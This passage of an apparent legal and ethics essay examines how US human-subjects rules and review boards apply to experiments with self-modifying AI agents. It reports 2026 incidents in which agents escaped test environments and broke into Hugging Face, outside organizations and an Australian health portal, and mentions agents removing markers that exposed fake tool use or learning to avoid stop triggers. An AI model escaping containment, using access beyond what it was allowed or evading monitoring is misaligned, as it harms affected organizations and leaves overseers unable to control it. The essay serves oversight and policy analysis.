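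The chemist is not a perfect comparison either, because her email has nothing to do with her experiment, while the agent's log is the experiment's data. A reasonable compromise would depend on what the researchers could foresee. If a team gives an agent access to a working clinic's files, it should expect the agent to open some of them. The copying is then part of the method, and the team obtains whatever the agent copies. If an agent unexpectedly breaks out of a sealed environment, the team did not set out to get anything from outside. On this view, the team obtains nothing for research until it knows what it has and decides to use it. The rule does not include this distinction, though, and a strict board could reject it.

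The patients might therefore become human subjects at any of four moments:

1. The agent opens the file.
2. The laboratory's computers save the contents in a log.
3. A researcher reads the log.
4. The team analyzes the log as data.

By the fourth, the meaning of "obtains" hardly matters, because the team is studying the information. The team could still argue that it is studying the agent's conduct and doesn't want to know anything "about" the patients. SACHRP thought investigators should not have to ask whether identifiable information is "about" someone, so a board that followed the committee would find that the study involves human subjects.

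The exemption for reusing data without recording identities may not apply, because a log that copies a file word for word includes the names in it. A laboratory that expects its agent to encounter private files could have software remove names before saving the log. This would strengthen the laboratory's claim to the exemption and protect the patients.

### Hugging Face

In 2026, agents reached real systems in several tests run by AI companies. The Common Rule usually does not cover such privately funded work, so it is useful to ask what would have happened if an American university had run the same tests as research under a federal grant.

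In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. In pursuit of their assigned tasks, agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production "workers", the programs that process datasets. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials, limited internal data and some rows from private datasets. They also accessed Hugging Face's internal messaging platform.

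Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was then still investigating whether the intrusion had affected customers. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later, more detailed account, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13. The agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, all apparently connected to the kind of test they were taking. The only customer records they read were "operational metadata tied to search queries".

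On these facts, a university would probably have had no human subject, because it would have been measuring what its models could do. Computer code, test problems and most technical details of a company's servers are not information about a living individual. Hugging Face's staff had to respond around the clock, but the university would not have been studying them. If it had used the break-in to compare how quickly individual employees noticed the agents, those employees would have been subjects under the contact route.

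The search records are the most likely exception. Searches can reveal a good deal about people, who may reasonably expect them to stay private. If the records identified users, those users became subjects on the broad reading of "obtains" when the agents' logs saved the records. On the narrow reading, they became subjects only if researchers later used the records in their research. The messaging platform raises the same issue. Access alone would not have made employees subjects, but a private message about an employee's health, saved in a log under her name, could have made her one.

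A university in OpenAI's position might have had trouble claiming that it could not foresee any of this. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet in unintended ways in May, and the company concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Under the compromise about foreseeable copying, a team that had seen such signals and continued the tests would have a weaker excuse for what its agents copied.

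Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the break-in to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the laboratory. Whether or not a prosecution would succeed, the Act covers unauthorized access to computers, so it can apply to an experiment that has no human subjects.

### The three organizations that Anthropic's models reached

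OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, a model gained access to an outside organization's real systems. Three organizations were affected, one of them in four of the runs. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

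The scale differed in each incident:

- In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact.
- In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to reach more of its systems.
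- In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

At a university, the first incident would have been the most likely to involve human subjects. "Production data" means only that an organization was using the data, and Anthropic's account does not specify whether the rows described people. If the rows contained only machine settings, they would not have made anyone a subject. If they contained customers' names and orders, then on the broad reading the customers could have become subjects when the data entered the record of the test. On the narrow reading, the customers would have become subjects only if the researchers went on to use the data in a study.

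The second and third incidents would probably have created no human subjects, because they involved computer systems rather than information about people: 15 computers, a security company's credentials, and a scan showing which of 9,000 targets responded. The second incident would have created a subject if the package had run on somebody's personal laptop and sent back private documents. The laptop's owner would then be in the same position as the clinic's patients, even though neither the model nor the researchers had chosen that person.

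The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, and the two organizations it reached had not noticed anything either. If a university had run that earliest test and the agent had copied personal records, then under the broad reading the university could have had human subjects for about three months without knowing it or having a board's approval. The narrow reading avoids this problem, but the university could then have held people's records for the same three months without the rule applying.

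### The Australian Medicare portal

The third case began as a research task rather than a hacking test. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. On June 18, 2026, after the system refused some of its requests, the agent got into the infrastructure behind a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

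OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 and notified the responsible Australian agency on September 10, 84 days after the breach happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as finding "no evidence of patient records being accessed". In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese is more cautious and says that no personal information is believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

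The kind of data on the portal matters more than the fact that it concerned health. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian report from bzh.life based on Reuters, says that according to Richard Marles, the defense minister, the portal held aggregate statistics about the use of medical services and no personal medical data, bank details or medical histories. A count of Australians who had a certain operation comes from facts about individual patients, but it doesn't reveal who they are. If a university had run the agent, then on this account its experiment would have had no human subject at any point, even though the agent entered a government health system without permission and changed what was on a server.

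A very detailed table could be an exception. If a non-public file showed that one person in a small town had received a rare treatment, a researcher might readily work out who that person was. The patient would then arguably be a subject, on the broad reading of "obtains", as soon as the file reached the agent's log.

The agent may also have affected the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, though TechRadar reports that nobody has confirmed this yet. If an agent turned out to have copied a named patient's file or an individual's criminal record from one of them, the university's answer would change too. On the broad reading, that person would have been a human subject from the day the agent saved the record, even if the researchers only learned of it months later.

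## When people become involved after an experiment has begun

An agent that writes to a stranger or copies a patient's file can give a study its first human subject long after anyone last considered whether the study needed review. Two provisions of the Common Rule, 46.118 and 46.119, cover research that acquires subjects late. Both suit researchers who decide to involve people and then ask a review board, but they are a poor fit for a self-modifying agent, which can involve people before anyone has decided to.

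### The two provisions on timing

Section 46.118 covers awards whose applicants know they may involve human subjects but do not yet have definite plans for doing so. The examples in the HHS text are grants that let an institution choose its own projects, research training grants, and projects in which involving people depends on first completing an instrument, an animal study or the purification of a compound. The researchers may not involve any human subject until a board has approved the project and the institution has certified the approval to the agency, unless the research is exempt or the agency has waived the policy.

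Suppose a laboratory plans to spend a year building an agent in a sealed environment and a second year testing it on volunteers. Under the Common Rule, the agent is much like an unfinished instrument, so the laboratory can build it without review but needs approval before the first volunteer interacts with it.

eCFR's *Research undertaken without the intention of involving human subjects* (section 46.119) applies when someone proposes involving human subjects in research that began without that intention. Before they can be involved, and with the same exceptions, a board must review and approve the research, the institution must certify this to the agency that supports the work, and the agency must give final approval to the change. The agency's approval is easy to overlook because researchers tend to think of the board's approval as final.

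### A proposal, not an accident

Section 46.119 applies when someone proposes to involve people in the research, not when they become involved by accident. The board has to review the research "first", and the agency has to approve a "proposed change", which is impossible for an email that an agent has already sent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) had the same trigger, so the wording is not a slip in the latest revision. In its answers to investigators' questions, HHS explains how to change an approved study and whom to consult if a change might end an exemption, but it does not discuss studies that gain subjects by accident.

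Section 46.119 does not specify who must propose involving human subjects. Agents often write out a plan before they act, and if the agent is the researchers' instrument, its plan to email 40 strangers might count as their proposal. That reading stretches the word too far, because a proposal here is something that a board can review and an institution can certify. But the argument is much stronger once a researcher has read the plan, wants to study how the strangers respond and lets the agent continue, because a person has then decided to involve human subjects, even if the agent had the idea.

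The narrow reading does not excuse an accident that creates a human subject, because prior approval is required whatever anyone intended. Section 46.122 also bars spending federal funds on human subjects research that has not met the policy's requirements. If a strict board decides that a laboratory "obtained" private records when its agent copied them, the laboratory has been conducting unapproved research, and 46.119 provides no way to correct that. On the more lenient reading of "obtains", nobody becomes a subject until the researchers decide to study what the agent copied. That decision is a proposal, so 46.119 works fairly well in that case.

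Section 46.118 looks stricter because it forbids involving subjects before approval, but it probably doesn't cover a laboratory that only foresees a risk of contact. A laboratory that plans to give its agent an open internet connection may well know, when it applies for the grant, that the agent could contact people. The examples in 46.118, however, all concern subjects whom researchers will choose to involve later.

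### Approval after the fact

A board cannot approve research that has already happened. OHRP (2009) lists conducting nonexempt research without a board's approval among its findings of noncompliance, and later additions include a 2013 letter to Boston University Medical Center. The University of South Alabama's *Research Procedures Conducted Without IRB Approval* classifies all such research as serious noncompliance.

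Universities disagree about what researchers may do with data collected without IRB approval. The University of California, Santa Barbara's *Data Collection without IRB Approval* (2015) says that the federal regulations do not address the question, and that the board can neither order investigators to destroy the data nor stop them from publishing. South Alabama takes the same position. Santa Barbara's board can still make investigators tell a journal's editor that they had no approval, collect the data again with approval, or ask participants for permission to use the existing data. It can also recommend that university officials forbid publication. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville (2022) tells researchers that they cannot use such data and must destroy it. If the other two universities are right about the regulations, that is a local policy rather than a federal requirement.

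The closest federal statement is a 1991 letter that OHRP's predecessor sent to institutions and HHS still publishes. Under the letter, doctors may give emergency treatment without a review board's approval, but they may not claim it as research or include its outcome in any report of a research activity. The same rule applied to AI agents would keep strangers' replies to an agent's unplanned email out of any paper. The comparison is imperfect because the letter concerns treatment that doctors might relabel as research, whereas an agent experiment is research from the start and only its contact with people is unplanned.

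Journals may refuse the work whatever the university decides. COPE, which advises editors on publication ethics, discussed a manuscript that a journal had rejected. The authors had applied to their board and apparently gone ahead assuming it would approve. COPE's forum noted that most universities did not allow retrospective approval, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

But a committee can assess finished work without approving it. *As Steady as a Rock!*, a Dutch study of a sports club for schoolchildren with behavioral problems, began before the researchers had any committee to approach. Maastricht University's new committee refused retrospective approval, then reviewed the project and found that it met the university's ethical standards. An American board could give a similar opinion about an agent's unplanned messages, but if the Common Rule had required approval, that opinion would not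 satisfy it.

### Changes and problems in an approved study

Investigators whose study a board has approved must get the board's approval before changing it, unless the change removes an apparent immediate hazard to subjects. They may make such a change at once and should then report it. So a laboratory does not have to wait for permission to switch off an agent that has begun to threaten its subjects. Harvard's *Researcher Responsibilities After Review* does not require approval for changes to exempt studies.

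The rule refers to changes "in a research activity", and not every change in an agent is one. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds in two weeks. If a study like it had human subjects and needed approval for each new version, its board would receive almost six requests a day. A workable test is whether the new version alters something the board relied on when it approved the study, such as who the subjects are, what happens to them, what risks they run or what the researchers learn about them. Under this test, gaining the ability to send text messages or starting to keep notes on each subject's temper would count as a change in the research activity, but editing files faster would not.

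If the researchers replace the underlying language model, they are proposing a change and can apply that test beforehand. If the agent rewrites itself beyond the limits the board approved, nobody has proposed a change. But the investigators must also conduct the research on the approved terms, and the research no longer follows them. HHS guidance from 2007 gives a medical parallel, in which a pharmacy technician mistakenly prepares ten times the approved dose of an experimental drug. The subject suffers no detectable harm, but the investigators must still report the error as an unanticipated problem.

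The rule requires prompt reporting of unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others" but does not define them. According to the guidance, which predates the 2018 text but which the department says still reflects its thinking, a problem qualifies if it meets three criteria:

1. It is unexpected, given the approved plan and the people in the study.
2. The research caused it, or there is a reasonable possibility that it did.
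3. It suggests that the research puts subjects or others at greater risk of physical, psychological, economic or social harm than anyone had recognized.

HHS recommends that investigators report the problem to the board within one week if it is a serious medical event and within two weeks otherwise. The institution should tell its own officials, the supporting agency and OHRP within a month after the board receives the report.

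The words "or others" matter most for agents. In one of HHS's examples, subjects received a biological product from donors who had not been properly screened for viruses. This endangered the subjects and possibly their sexual partners, who were not in the study. An agent in an approved study could likewise endanger strangers, and the investigators would have to report the problem even though the strangers were not subjects.

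Investigators have neither duty when their project has no human subjects. They have no approved terms to depart from, and HHS limits its guidance on unanticipated problems to nonexempt human subjects research. If an agent in an approved study with 20 consenting volunteers also sends risky advice to 40 strangers, the researchers must report it to the board. The Common Rule does not require them to tell anyone if the same agent sends the same advice during a study with no human subjects.

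### From day 0 to day 20

Suppose a university laboratory has a federal grant to study an agent that repairs software in a sealed environment.

On day 0, the university's review office determines that the project has no human subjects. The Common Rule doesn't require a letter from the office saying so, or any further step. A careful laboratory would get the letter anyway, tell the office what the agent could reach if its isolation failed, and stop the agent from sending email.

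On day 12, the agent finds a network connection that somebody left open and emails 40 open-source maintainers to offer fixes, and 15 reply overnight. Even if each message counts as an interaction, the laboratory has not studied the replies, so the maintainers are probably not subjects and the Common Rule requires nothing. A strict review board might still count a maintainer as a subject if their reply contained private information.

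A researcher reads the logs on day 13. If the project still has no human subjects, the Common Rule does not require the laboratory to stop the run or report it. In an approved study, HHS's guidance would have given the investigators until day 27 to tell the board, if the messages met the three criteria. A careful laboratory would stop the agent immediately and restrict access to the replies. A named person would write to all 40 maintainers, explain that software had contacted them by mistake, and warn them not to install the repairs until someone had checked them. The laboratory would also tell the review office, because the determination from day 0 described a project in which the agent wrote to nobody. Reading the replies to check whether anyone was harmed raises a separate question about what counts as research.

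On *day 20*, the team proposes to publish an analysis of how the 15 maintainers replied and whether they suspected a machine. This proposal triggers 46.119. Unless the analysis is exempt, nobody may begin it or spend grant money on it until the board has approved it, the university has certified the approval and the agency has agreed to the change.

An exemption is possible but awkward. The exemptions for harmless interventions and for surveys do not cover unsolicited emails, so the team would have to use the one for secondary research. It could argue that the replies are a by-product of another activity, and could record them without names. But that exemption requires that the investigator not contact the subjects, so the team could not also ask them for permission. The letter from day 13 should not count against the team, since its purpose was to prevent harm, but the regulation makes no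 exception for such contact.

If the study is not exempt, the board must decide whether approving the analysis would also retroactively approve the emails. It could reasonably decide that it would not, because nobody was conducting research about the maintainers on day 12 and the analysis has not begun. But a laboratory could exploit this reasoning by containing its agents carelessly and then studying whatever data they collect. Before approving the analysis, a board should ask how foreseeable the contact was. It should also be reluctant to waive consent, because the team has all 15 addresses and can easily ask for it. A careful laboratory would use only the replies of maintainers who consented.

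More simply, the team can publish an account of how the agent got out and what it sent, without analyzing the replies. This account is about the agent, so it needs no approval. But if the team had already classified the replies by day 20, it would have conducted human subjects research without review, unless that work was exempt. At Santa Barbara it might then have to ask the maintainers' permission or tell the journal, and at Edwardsville it would have to destroy the data.

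### Stop conditions agreed in advance

A laboratory could settle some of these questions on day 0 by listing the events that will stop a run and send the project to the review office. The list might include any message to an outside address, connection to an unapproved computer, personal record in a log, or attempt by the agent to alter the monitoring. Software would stop the run, and the laboratory would not restart it until the office had looked at the project again.

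Medical researchers already work this way. HHS suggests that a plan for monitoring subjects' safety might name the "specific triggers or stopping rules" that require action, who watches for them and how quickly that person must report. It also thinks a board generally shouldn't do the monitoring itself. In an agent study, the laboratory or an independent monitor would watch the run and report to the board only if something stopped it.

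The main advantage of an automatic stop is that the researchers decide what to do before they have 15 interesting replies in front of them. It would also shorten the delay before anyone notices, which was about three months in one of the 2026 incidents. Restarting an agent after a stop is a deliberate act, so a team that wants to continue the contact and study it cannot easily call the next message an accident, and 46.119 would apply in time to be useful.

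There are several objections to a list of triggers. The Common Rule gives a review office no authority to impose one on a project without human subjects, and the office may not want the reports. The list covers only what its writers anticipated. An agent might also learn to avoid the triggers, much as some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents removed the markers that exposed their fake tool use. Overly sensitive triggers could ruin a long, expensive run because of a harmless connection.

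Foreseeing an event can also weaken the duty to report it. Investigators in an approved study must report a problem only if it is unexpected. In one of HHS's examples, a subject in a trial has a stroke, and the investigators need not report it because the protocol predicted strokes at about that rate. If a protocol predicted that an agent would occasionally email strangers, those emails might not have to be reported either. For a project without subjects, a list of such predictions might also be used later as evidence that the laboratory knew its agent could reach people and went ahead, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the list out.

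Universities could remove much of that disincentive by treating a stop list as evidence of care and by writing into the list a duty to report the events on it, whether or not they were expected. The monitoring software would have to run somewhere the agent cannot change it. Some events would still be missed, but a laboratory with no list has to find every event by reading logs, as the one in the example did a day late.

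## Which risks a board may weigh once it has jurisdiction

If an agent experiment has even one human subject and is not exempt, a board must review it. But the Common Rule's approval criteria require the board to weigh only the risks to subjects, and they direct it to ignore some effects of the results. A board can therefore have full authority over a study without having to consider the people the study is most likely to hurt, if they are not subjects.

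### The approval criterion

The approval criteria are in section 46.111. To minimize risks to subjects, in the Social Security Administration's copy, researchers must use procedures that fit a sound research design and do not expose subjects to unnecessary risk. The next criterion, 46.111(a)(2), covers how the board weighs the risks that remain. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) has three parts:

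1. Risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to any benefits the subjects can expect and to the importance of the knowledge that may result.
2. The board should consider only risks and benefits that come from the research, leaving out those of treatment the subjects would receive anyway.
3. The board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as research risks within its responsibility.

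The bioethicist David Resnik notes that the criteria do not mention risks to investigators, identifiable third parties or communities.

This makes the weighing lopsided. If 20 volunteers test an agent that writes medical software, the board can count the importance of knowledge that may help millions of future patients, but it should not count the chance that hospitals will adopt the published method too early and harm some of those patients.

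In its October 2022 recommendations on AI, SACHRP found the same imbalance in the consent rules. Researchers must tell subjects about benefits to them "or to others", but only about foreseeable risks to the subjects themselves. The committee thought AI research benefited from this discrepancy because its most important harms fall on groups. It expected most boards to read the long-range-effects clause as ruling out protection against group harms from profiling or from reinforcing existing bias. For example, an agent that learns to screen job applicants from biased records could disadvantage a whole group without doing anything to the people in those records.

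Kusterbeck, a reporter, quotes Carolyn Riley Chapman of Harvard Medical School as saying that data-centered research may pose limited risks to participants but significant risks to groups and third parties. If so, a board that weighs only the risks to participants will underestimate the danger of such research.

In *Third-Party Risks in Research*, the philosopher Hausman (2007) notes that the criterion refers to the importance of the knowledge rather than its benefits, and that dangerous knowledge can be very important. He suggests that humans might be better off if scientists had never learned how to make nuclear weapons, and he doubts that the regulation's drafters thought knowledge always does good. In his view, the narrow criteria keep a difficult task manageable for committees that were not designed to make science policy.

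In agent research, a powerful method therefore counts in a study's favor. A better way for agents to find software flaws is important knowledge partly because it works so well, which would also make it dangerous if misused.

### Running the experiment and using its results

Hausman distinguishes "process-related" risks, which come from conducting research, from "outcome-related" risks, which come from its findings. The harm is process-related if an agent deletes a clinic's records during an experiment, and outcome-related if a criminal reads the paper and builds an agent that deletes records. The long-range-effects clause concerns "applying knowledge", so it excludes only the harm the criminal does from the board's review.

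It is less clear whether a board may consider risks to the clinic's patients, who are not subjects. Hausman thinks the criteria unambiguously limit boards to process-related risks to subjects, but SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) states that no specific language in the regulations prohibits boards from reviewing risks to other people. At OHRP's 2021 workshop on third-party risk, Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics at Northwestern University, said that some people think the long-range-effects clause excludes risks to third parties, while others think it only separates a board's review from policy analysis.

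SACHRP's reading of the text is better. A duty to weigh risks to subjects does not forbid a board from weighing other risks. The clause's example also supports this reading. Changes in public policy mostly affect people outside the study, and there would have been little need to exclude those effects if boards could never consider risks to anyone but subjects. The example is not conclusive, because the clause also excludes long-range effects on the subjects themselves. On balance, though, a board may consider risks to the clinic's patients but does not have to.

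Publication is hard to classify as either process or outcome. SACHRP would let boards consider direct harm from releasing results, such as stigma or loss of privacy. One study it discusses, on aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders, could stigmatize the families of adolescents with a juvenile record. A board could reduce that harm by asking for careful design and publication. The study might also lead officials to put such families under surveillance, but SACHRP considers this too speculative for a board to weigh.

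The discussion of stigma was advice to boards, so it need not conflict with the committee's prediction seven months later that most boards would read the clause as ruling out group harms.

### SACHRP's recommendation on non-subjects

The March 2022 document addresses how far boards should consider risks to non-subjects when they review human subjects research. SACHRP counts as non-subjects both people who face a study's risks and people who are only likely to face them. It avoids the word "bystander" because that suggests someone physically present, and some of these risks arise at a distance. The broader term suits software, which can harm someone in another country.

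The committee recommended that boards identify these risks and seek to minimize them. It gave several reasons:

- The Common Rule already requires reports of unanticipated problems that put subjects "or others" at risk, and a separate set of HHS rules makes boards consider risks to the fetus in research on pregnant women.
- The Belmont Report recognizes that research can affect subjects' families and society, although it gives special weight to risks to subjects.
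- Beginning in 1975, the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men in the Tuskegee study.
- Many boards already consider such risks routinely.

SACHRP also worried about "mission creep", in which boards take on so many duties that they neglect their main one, so it recommended that boards consider risks to non-subjects only when those risks are more than minimal. It said boards should take particular responsibility for people who do not know about a risk and cannot protect themselves. It also said a board should be able to rely on another body's review when that body has the expertise and authority to manage the risk, as a radiation safety committee does.

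The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) suggested judging each risk by its probability, its magnitude, whether anyone could foresee it, and how directly the research would cause it. If a subject in an infection study gives the disease to a relative, the relative's illness is a direct result of the research. If the relative then has a rare reaction to a drug prescribed for the illness, SACHRP does not consider the reaction a direct result. Similarly, if an agent's faulty update destroys someone's files, the loss of the files is a direct result of the experiment, but if that person then misses a deadline and is fired, the loss of the job is not.

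Two of these limits work poorly for agents. One is foreseeability. SACHRP says that people cannot ordinarily predict a risk that has never occurred, even if it later proves common. A self-modifying agent is supposed to do new things, so many of its risks would fall outside the recommendation until they had happened once. Escape from a test environment is now foreseeable, because several agents reached outside systems in 2026.

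The minimal-risk threshold concerns the risk to each person. Nir Eyal told OHRP's workshop that the chance that something bad will happen to someone rises with the number of third parties. If a faulty update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously harming each user, a board might call the risk to any one user minimal. But if a million people install the update, about ten of them will be seriously harmed.

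The recommendation concerns only what a board considers when it is already reviewing research with human subjects, and does not determine which studies it reviews. In October 2022, SACHRP incorporated it by reference into its recommendations on AI, but this could not bring a contained agent experiment before a board.

### Asking whether anyone was harmed

A laboratory whose agent has sent faulty code to strangers may want to ask them what happened. According to SACHRP, collecting identifiable information about non-subjects solely to assess their exposure to risk is generally not research, because it does not aim at generalizable knowledge. Answering the laboratory's questions would therefore not make the strangers human subjects.

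SACHRP's main example is a woman who becomes pregnant while her partner is in a drug trial. The sponsor wants to know how the pregnancy turns out. Some people consider her a human subject, since the sponsor would have no reason to collect the information without the trial. SACHRP said she is not one unless other factors are present, but that the board should at least require her permission before the researchers contact her or collect and use the information.

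This view weakens the perverse incentive for laboratories to avoid asking how an agent's actions affected people. The word "solely" is an important limit, though, because laboratories that study agent safety are studying such harm and will often be tempted to use the answers in their research too.

### Whether boards should have this job

Scholars on both sides of this debate agree that somebody should protect third parties. They disagree about whether review boards should do it.

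*Protecting Third Parties in Human Subjects Research* (Resnik and Sharp, 2006) begins with an imaginary study that recruits 50 heads of households to compare two test kits for cockroach allergens. In SACHRP's version, the researchers also exterminate the insects, so pesticides might reach the rest of the family or the neighbors. Resnik and Sharp argue that because everyone has a general duty to avoid causing harm, boards should address risks to third parties whom the research directly affects.

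At OHRP's workshop, Resnik said boards should consider only third parties they can identify, because protecting unidentified people begins to resemble making public policy. In a hard case for this view from the workshop's record, a research patient drives home before the anesthetic wears off and kills a stranger. Shah thought boards should not ignore such people. Resnik's limit would exclude many of the people an agent could harm. The maintainers of a software project are usually easy to identify, but nobody may know who will install their code.

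Resnik also warned that if boards refuse this work, universities' lawyers and risk managers will do it instead. He expected them to protect the institution even if that meant stopping important research.

Kimmelman (2020), in *Why IRBs should protect bystanders in human research*, also wants boards to protect third parties. At the workshop, he argued that the Belmont principles naturally extend to them and that harming them would damage public confidence in research. He saw no other established body capable of the task. To keep the work manageable, he proposed that boards ask three questions:

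1. Does the study pose a risk to bystanders?
2. Does a legitimate and effective way of managing that risk already exist?
3. If it does not, is the researchers' own plan good enough?

Hausman tests the opposite view on a case from the University of Wisconsin. Doctors wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient to keep the patient alive until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The board limited itself to the risks to the patient only after learning that others knew about the risk to the public. Hausman admits that this case makes it tempting to give boards the job, but he offers four reasons not to:

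- Protecting the public requires general policies, and boards have no formal way to coordinate their decisions or refer questions to lawmakers.
- Research on plants, animals or nanotechnology can endanger third parties too. If boards reviewed all of it, the work would swamp them, and if they reviewed only human subjects research, another body would have to duplicate their efforts.
- Protecting third parties may compete with protecting subjects, so the subjects could end up less safe.
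- Subjects normally consent to their risks and may receive some benefit. Third parties often do neither, so they presumably need stricter protection, but a board is likely to apply the same standards to both.

The argument about research without human subjects is the strongest of these for agent experiments, because many of them would never reach a board. It shows that boards cannot review every dangerous experiment, but it does not justify ignoring a danger in a study that a board is already reviewing. The argument about general policy is weaker, because a board does not need a national policy to ask whether an agent needs access to a live system.

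Others share Hausman's doubts. *Bystanders and ethical review of research* (2020) argues against giving boards oversight of harm to bystanders. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* opposes expanding their role to cover group harms, because the system is already overburdened and short of resources. At OHRP's workshop 14 years after his article, Hausman still thought boards would probably handle third-party risks badly, but he acknowledged that there was no obvious alternative.

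### How much risk third parties may bear

A board that considers third parties also has to decide how much risk to them is too much. In 2017, NIH consulted experts about a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. According to OHRP's workshop report, the experts thought consent and precautions could justify the risks to the volunteers, but they wanted the risk to third parties to be near zero. That was impossible because nobody knew how long a volunteer could pass on the virus. They advised NIH not to proceed at that time.

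Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania, who described the case, pointed out that the near-zero standard protects third parties more than the Common Rule protects subjects who have not consented. A board can waive consent for research with minimal risk, so she argued that minimal risk would be a more consistent limit for third parties. She also considered a looser standard from negligence law, under which people may impose reasonable risks on others without consent. Whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on the activity's value and whether it could be done more safely. She thought the choice between these standards depends on whether research risks are special.

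SACHRP says a board should start to consider a risk to third parties when it is more than minimal. In Fernandez Lynch's comparison with waived consent, the research should not proceed if the risk is more than minimal. A board that adopted both rules would examine only risks that were already too high, and would have to make the researchers reduce each one or refuse the study. Under the reasonableness standard, the board could allow some of them.

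### Twenty users and a public repository

Suppose a federally funded university laboratory recruits 20 programmers to work with a self-modifying coding agent for a month. They consent, and the laboratory studies how quickly they work and how far they trust the agent. The agent can also directly change the code in the public repository of a library that 50,000 other people use in their own programs. The laboratory collects no information about those people.

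The 20 programmers are human subjects, and the study is not exempt. In the table, "must" means the approval criteria require the board to weigh a risk, "may" means they neither require nor forbid it, and "may not" means the long-range-effects clause excludes the risk.

| Risk | Who bears it | Board's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a volunteer's work | Subjects | Must weigh | The research harms a subject |
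| The agent damages the repository from a volunteer's account, and the volunteer gets the blame | Subjects | Must weigh | The research harms a subject |
| The agent puts a flaw in the library, and people who install it lose their files | Non-subjects | May weigh | SACHRP says boards should, because the risk is more than minimal |
| The agent makes pointless changes that cost each maintainer a few minutes | Non-subjects | May weigh | SACHRP advises against routinely considering such small risks |
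| The agent copies itself onto strangers' computers during the study | Non-subjects | May weigh | The harm comes from running the experiment |
| The agent saves a stranger's private messages in its log | Possibly subjects | Must weigh if the stranger is a subject, otherwise may | Boards may disagree about what "obtains" means |
| Angry users of the library threaten the laboratory's staff | Research staff | May weigh | SACHRP suggests involving the university office responsible for staff safety |
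| The paper makes the repository's maintainers look careless | Non-subjects | May weigh, though boards may disagree | SACHRP counts stigma from publication as a direct harm |
| Criminals use the published method to write malicious software | The public | May not weigh | The harm comes from applying the results |
| Better agents put programmers out of work, including the volunteers | Subjects and the public | May not weigh | The clause excludes long-range effects even on subjects |

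The flaw in the library could do the most damage during the study. A board that weighed only what it is required to would compare modest risks to 20 people with knowledge that might help programmers everywhere, and would leave out the risk to the 50,000 strangers. If the volunteers also use the library, the board must consider the danger the flaw poses to them. Reducing that danger by keeping the flaw out of the library would also protect the strangers.

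The board may weigh in advance the risk that the self-improving agent spreads to other computers during the month, because that harm would come from running the study. It should not weigh the risk, however serious, that another laboratory later uses the published method and loses control of a more powerful system, because that harm would come from applying the results.

A sensible board would ask why the agent needs write access. If the laboratory wants to study how people work with the agent, a private copy of the repository would probably be enough. If it needs to test changes in the real library, a programmer could approve each one before it takes effect. At OHRP's workshop, Fernandez Lynch suggested that researchers identify relevant third parties in their applications and explain how they will protect them. This would let the board raise the matter before the agent changed anything.

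The laboratory could cite Hausman's reading of the criteria to argue that the strangers are outside the board's responsibility. The board could answer that a study must meet the criteria to be approved, but that the board need not approve every study that meets them. The rule does not settle the matter, so the result may depend on which board reviews the study. SACHRP recommended that boards consider writing their review of such risks into formal policy, which would at least let researchers know what to expect.

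The laboratory could also split the project in two. In the first experiment, the 20 volunteers would use the agent on a private copy of the repository. In the second, the laboratory would test the agent on the public repository without volunteers. The board would review the first experiment. The second would pose most of the danger to strangers, but it would have no human subjects, so the board would have no authority to review it.

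## Who is bound by the rule, and who could extend it

The Common Rule covers research only if it involves human subjects and has a federal connection. A laboratory can therefore split a project in two and keep the more dangerous half away from a review board if that half has no human subjects. A private company often doesn't need to split its project, because without a federal connection it can usually experiment on thousands of people without asking a board.

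### Federal support

The rule covers human subjects research that a participating agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. HHS's text defines an institution as "any public or private entity", so the rule can apply to companies. An AI company that takes a federal grant to study how people respond to its agents must follow the rule for that study, but it usually doesn't have to if it pays for the study itself.

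Federal agencies regulate nearly every company in some way, but the Common Rule covers research "otherwise subject to regulation" only if an agency has taken "appropriate administrative action" to apply the rule to it. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can investigate an AI company for deceiving its customers without bringing the company's experiments under the rule. The main exception for private companies comes from the FDA, whose separate rules depend on the product being tested. A company that tests a diagnostic agent on patients may therefore need a review board's approval even if it pays for the research itself.

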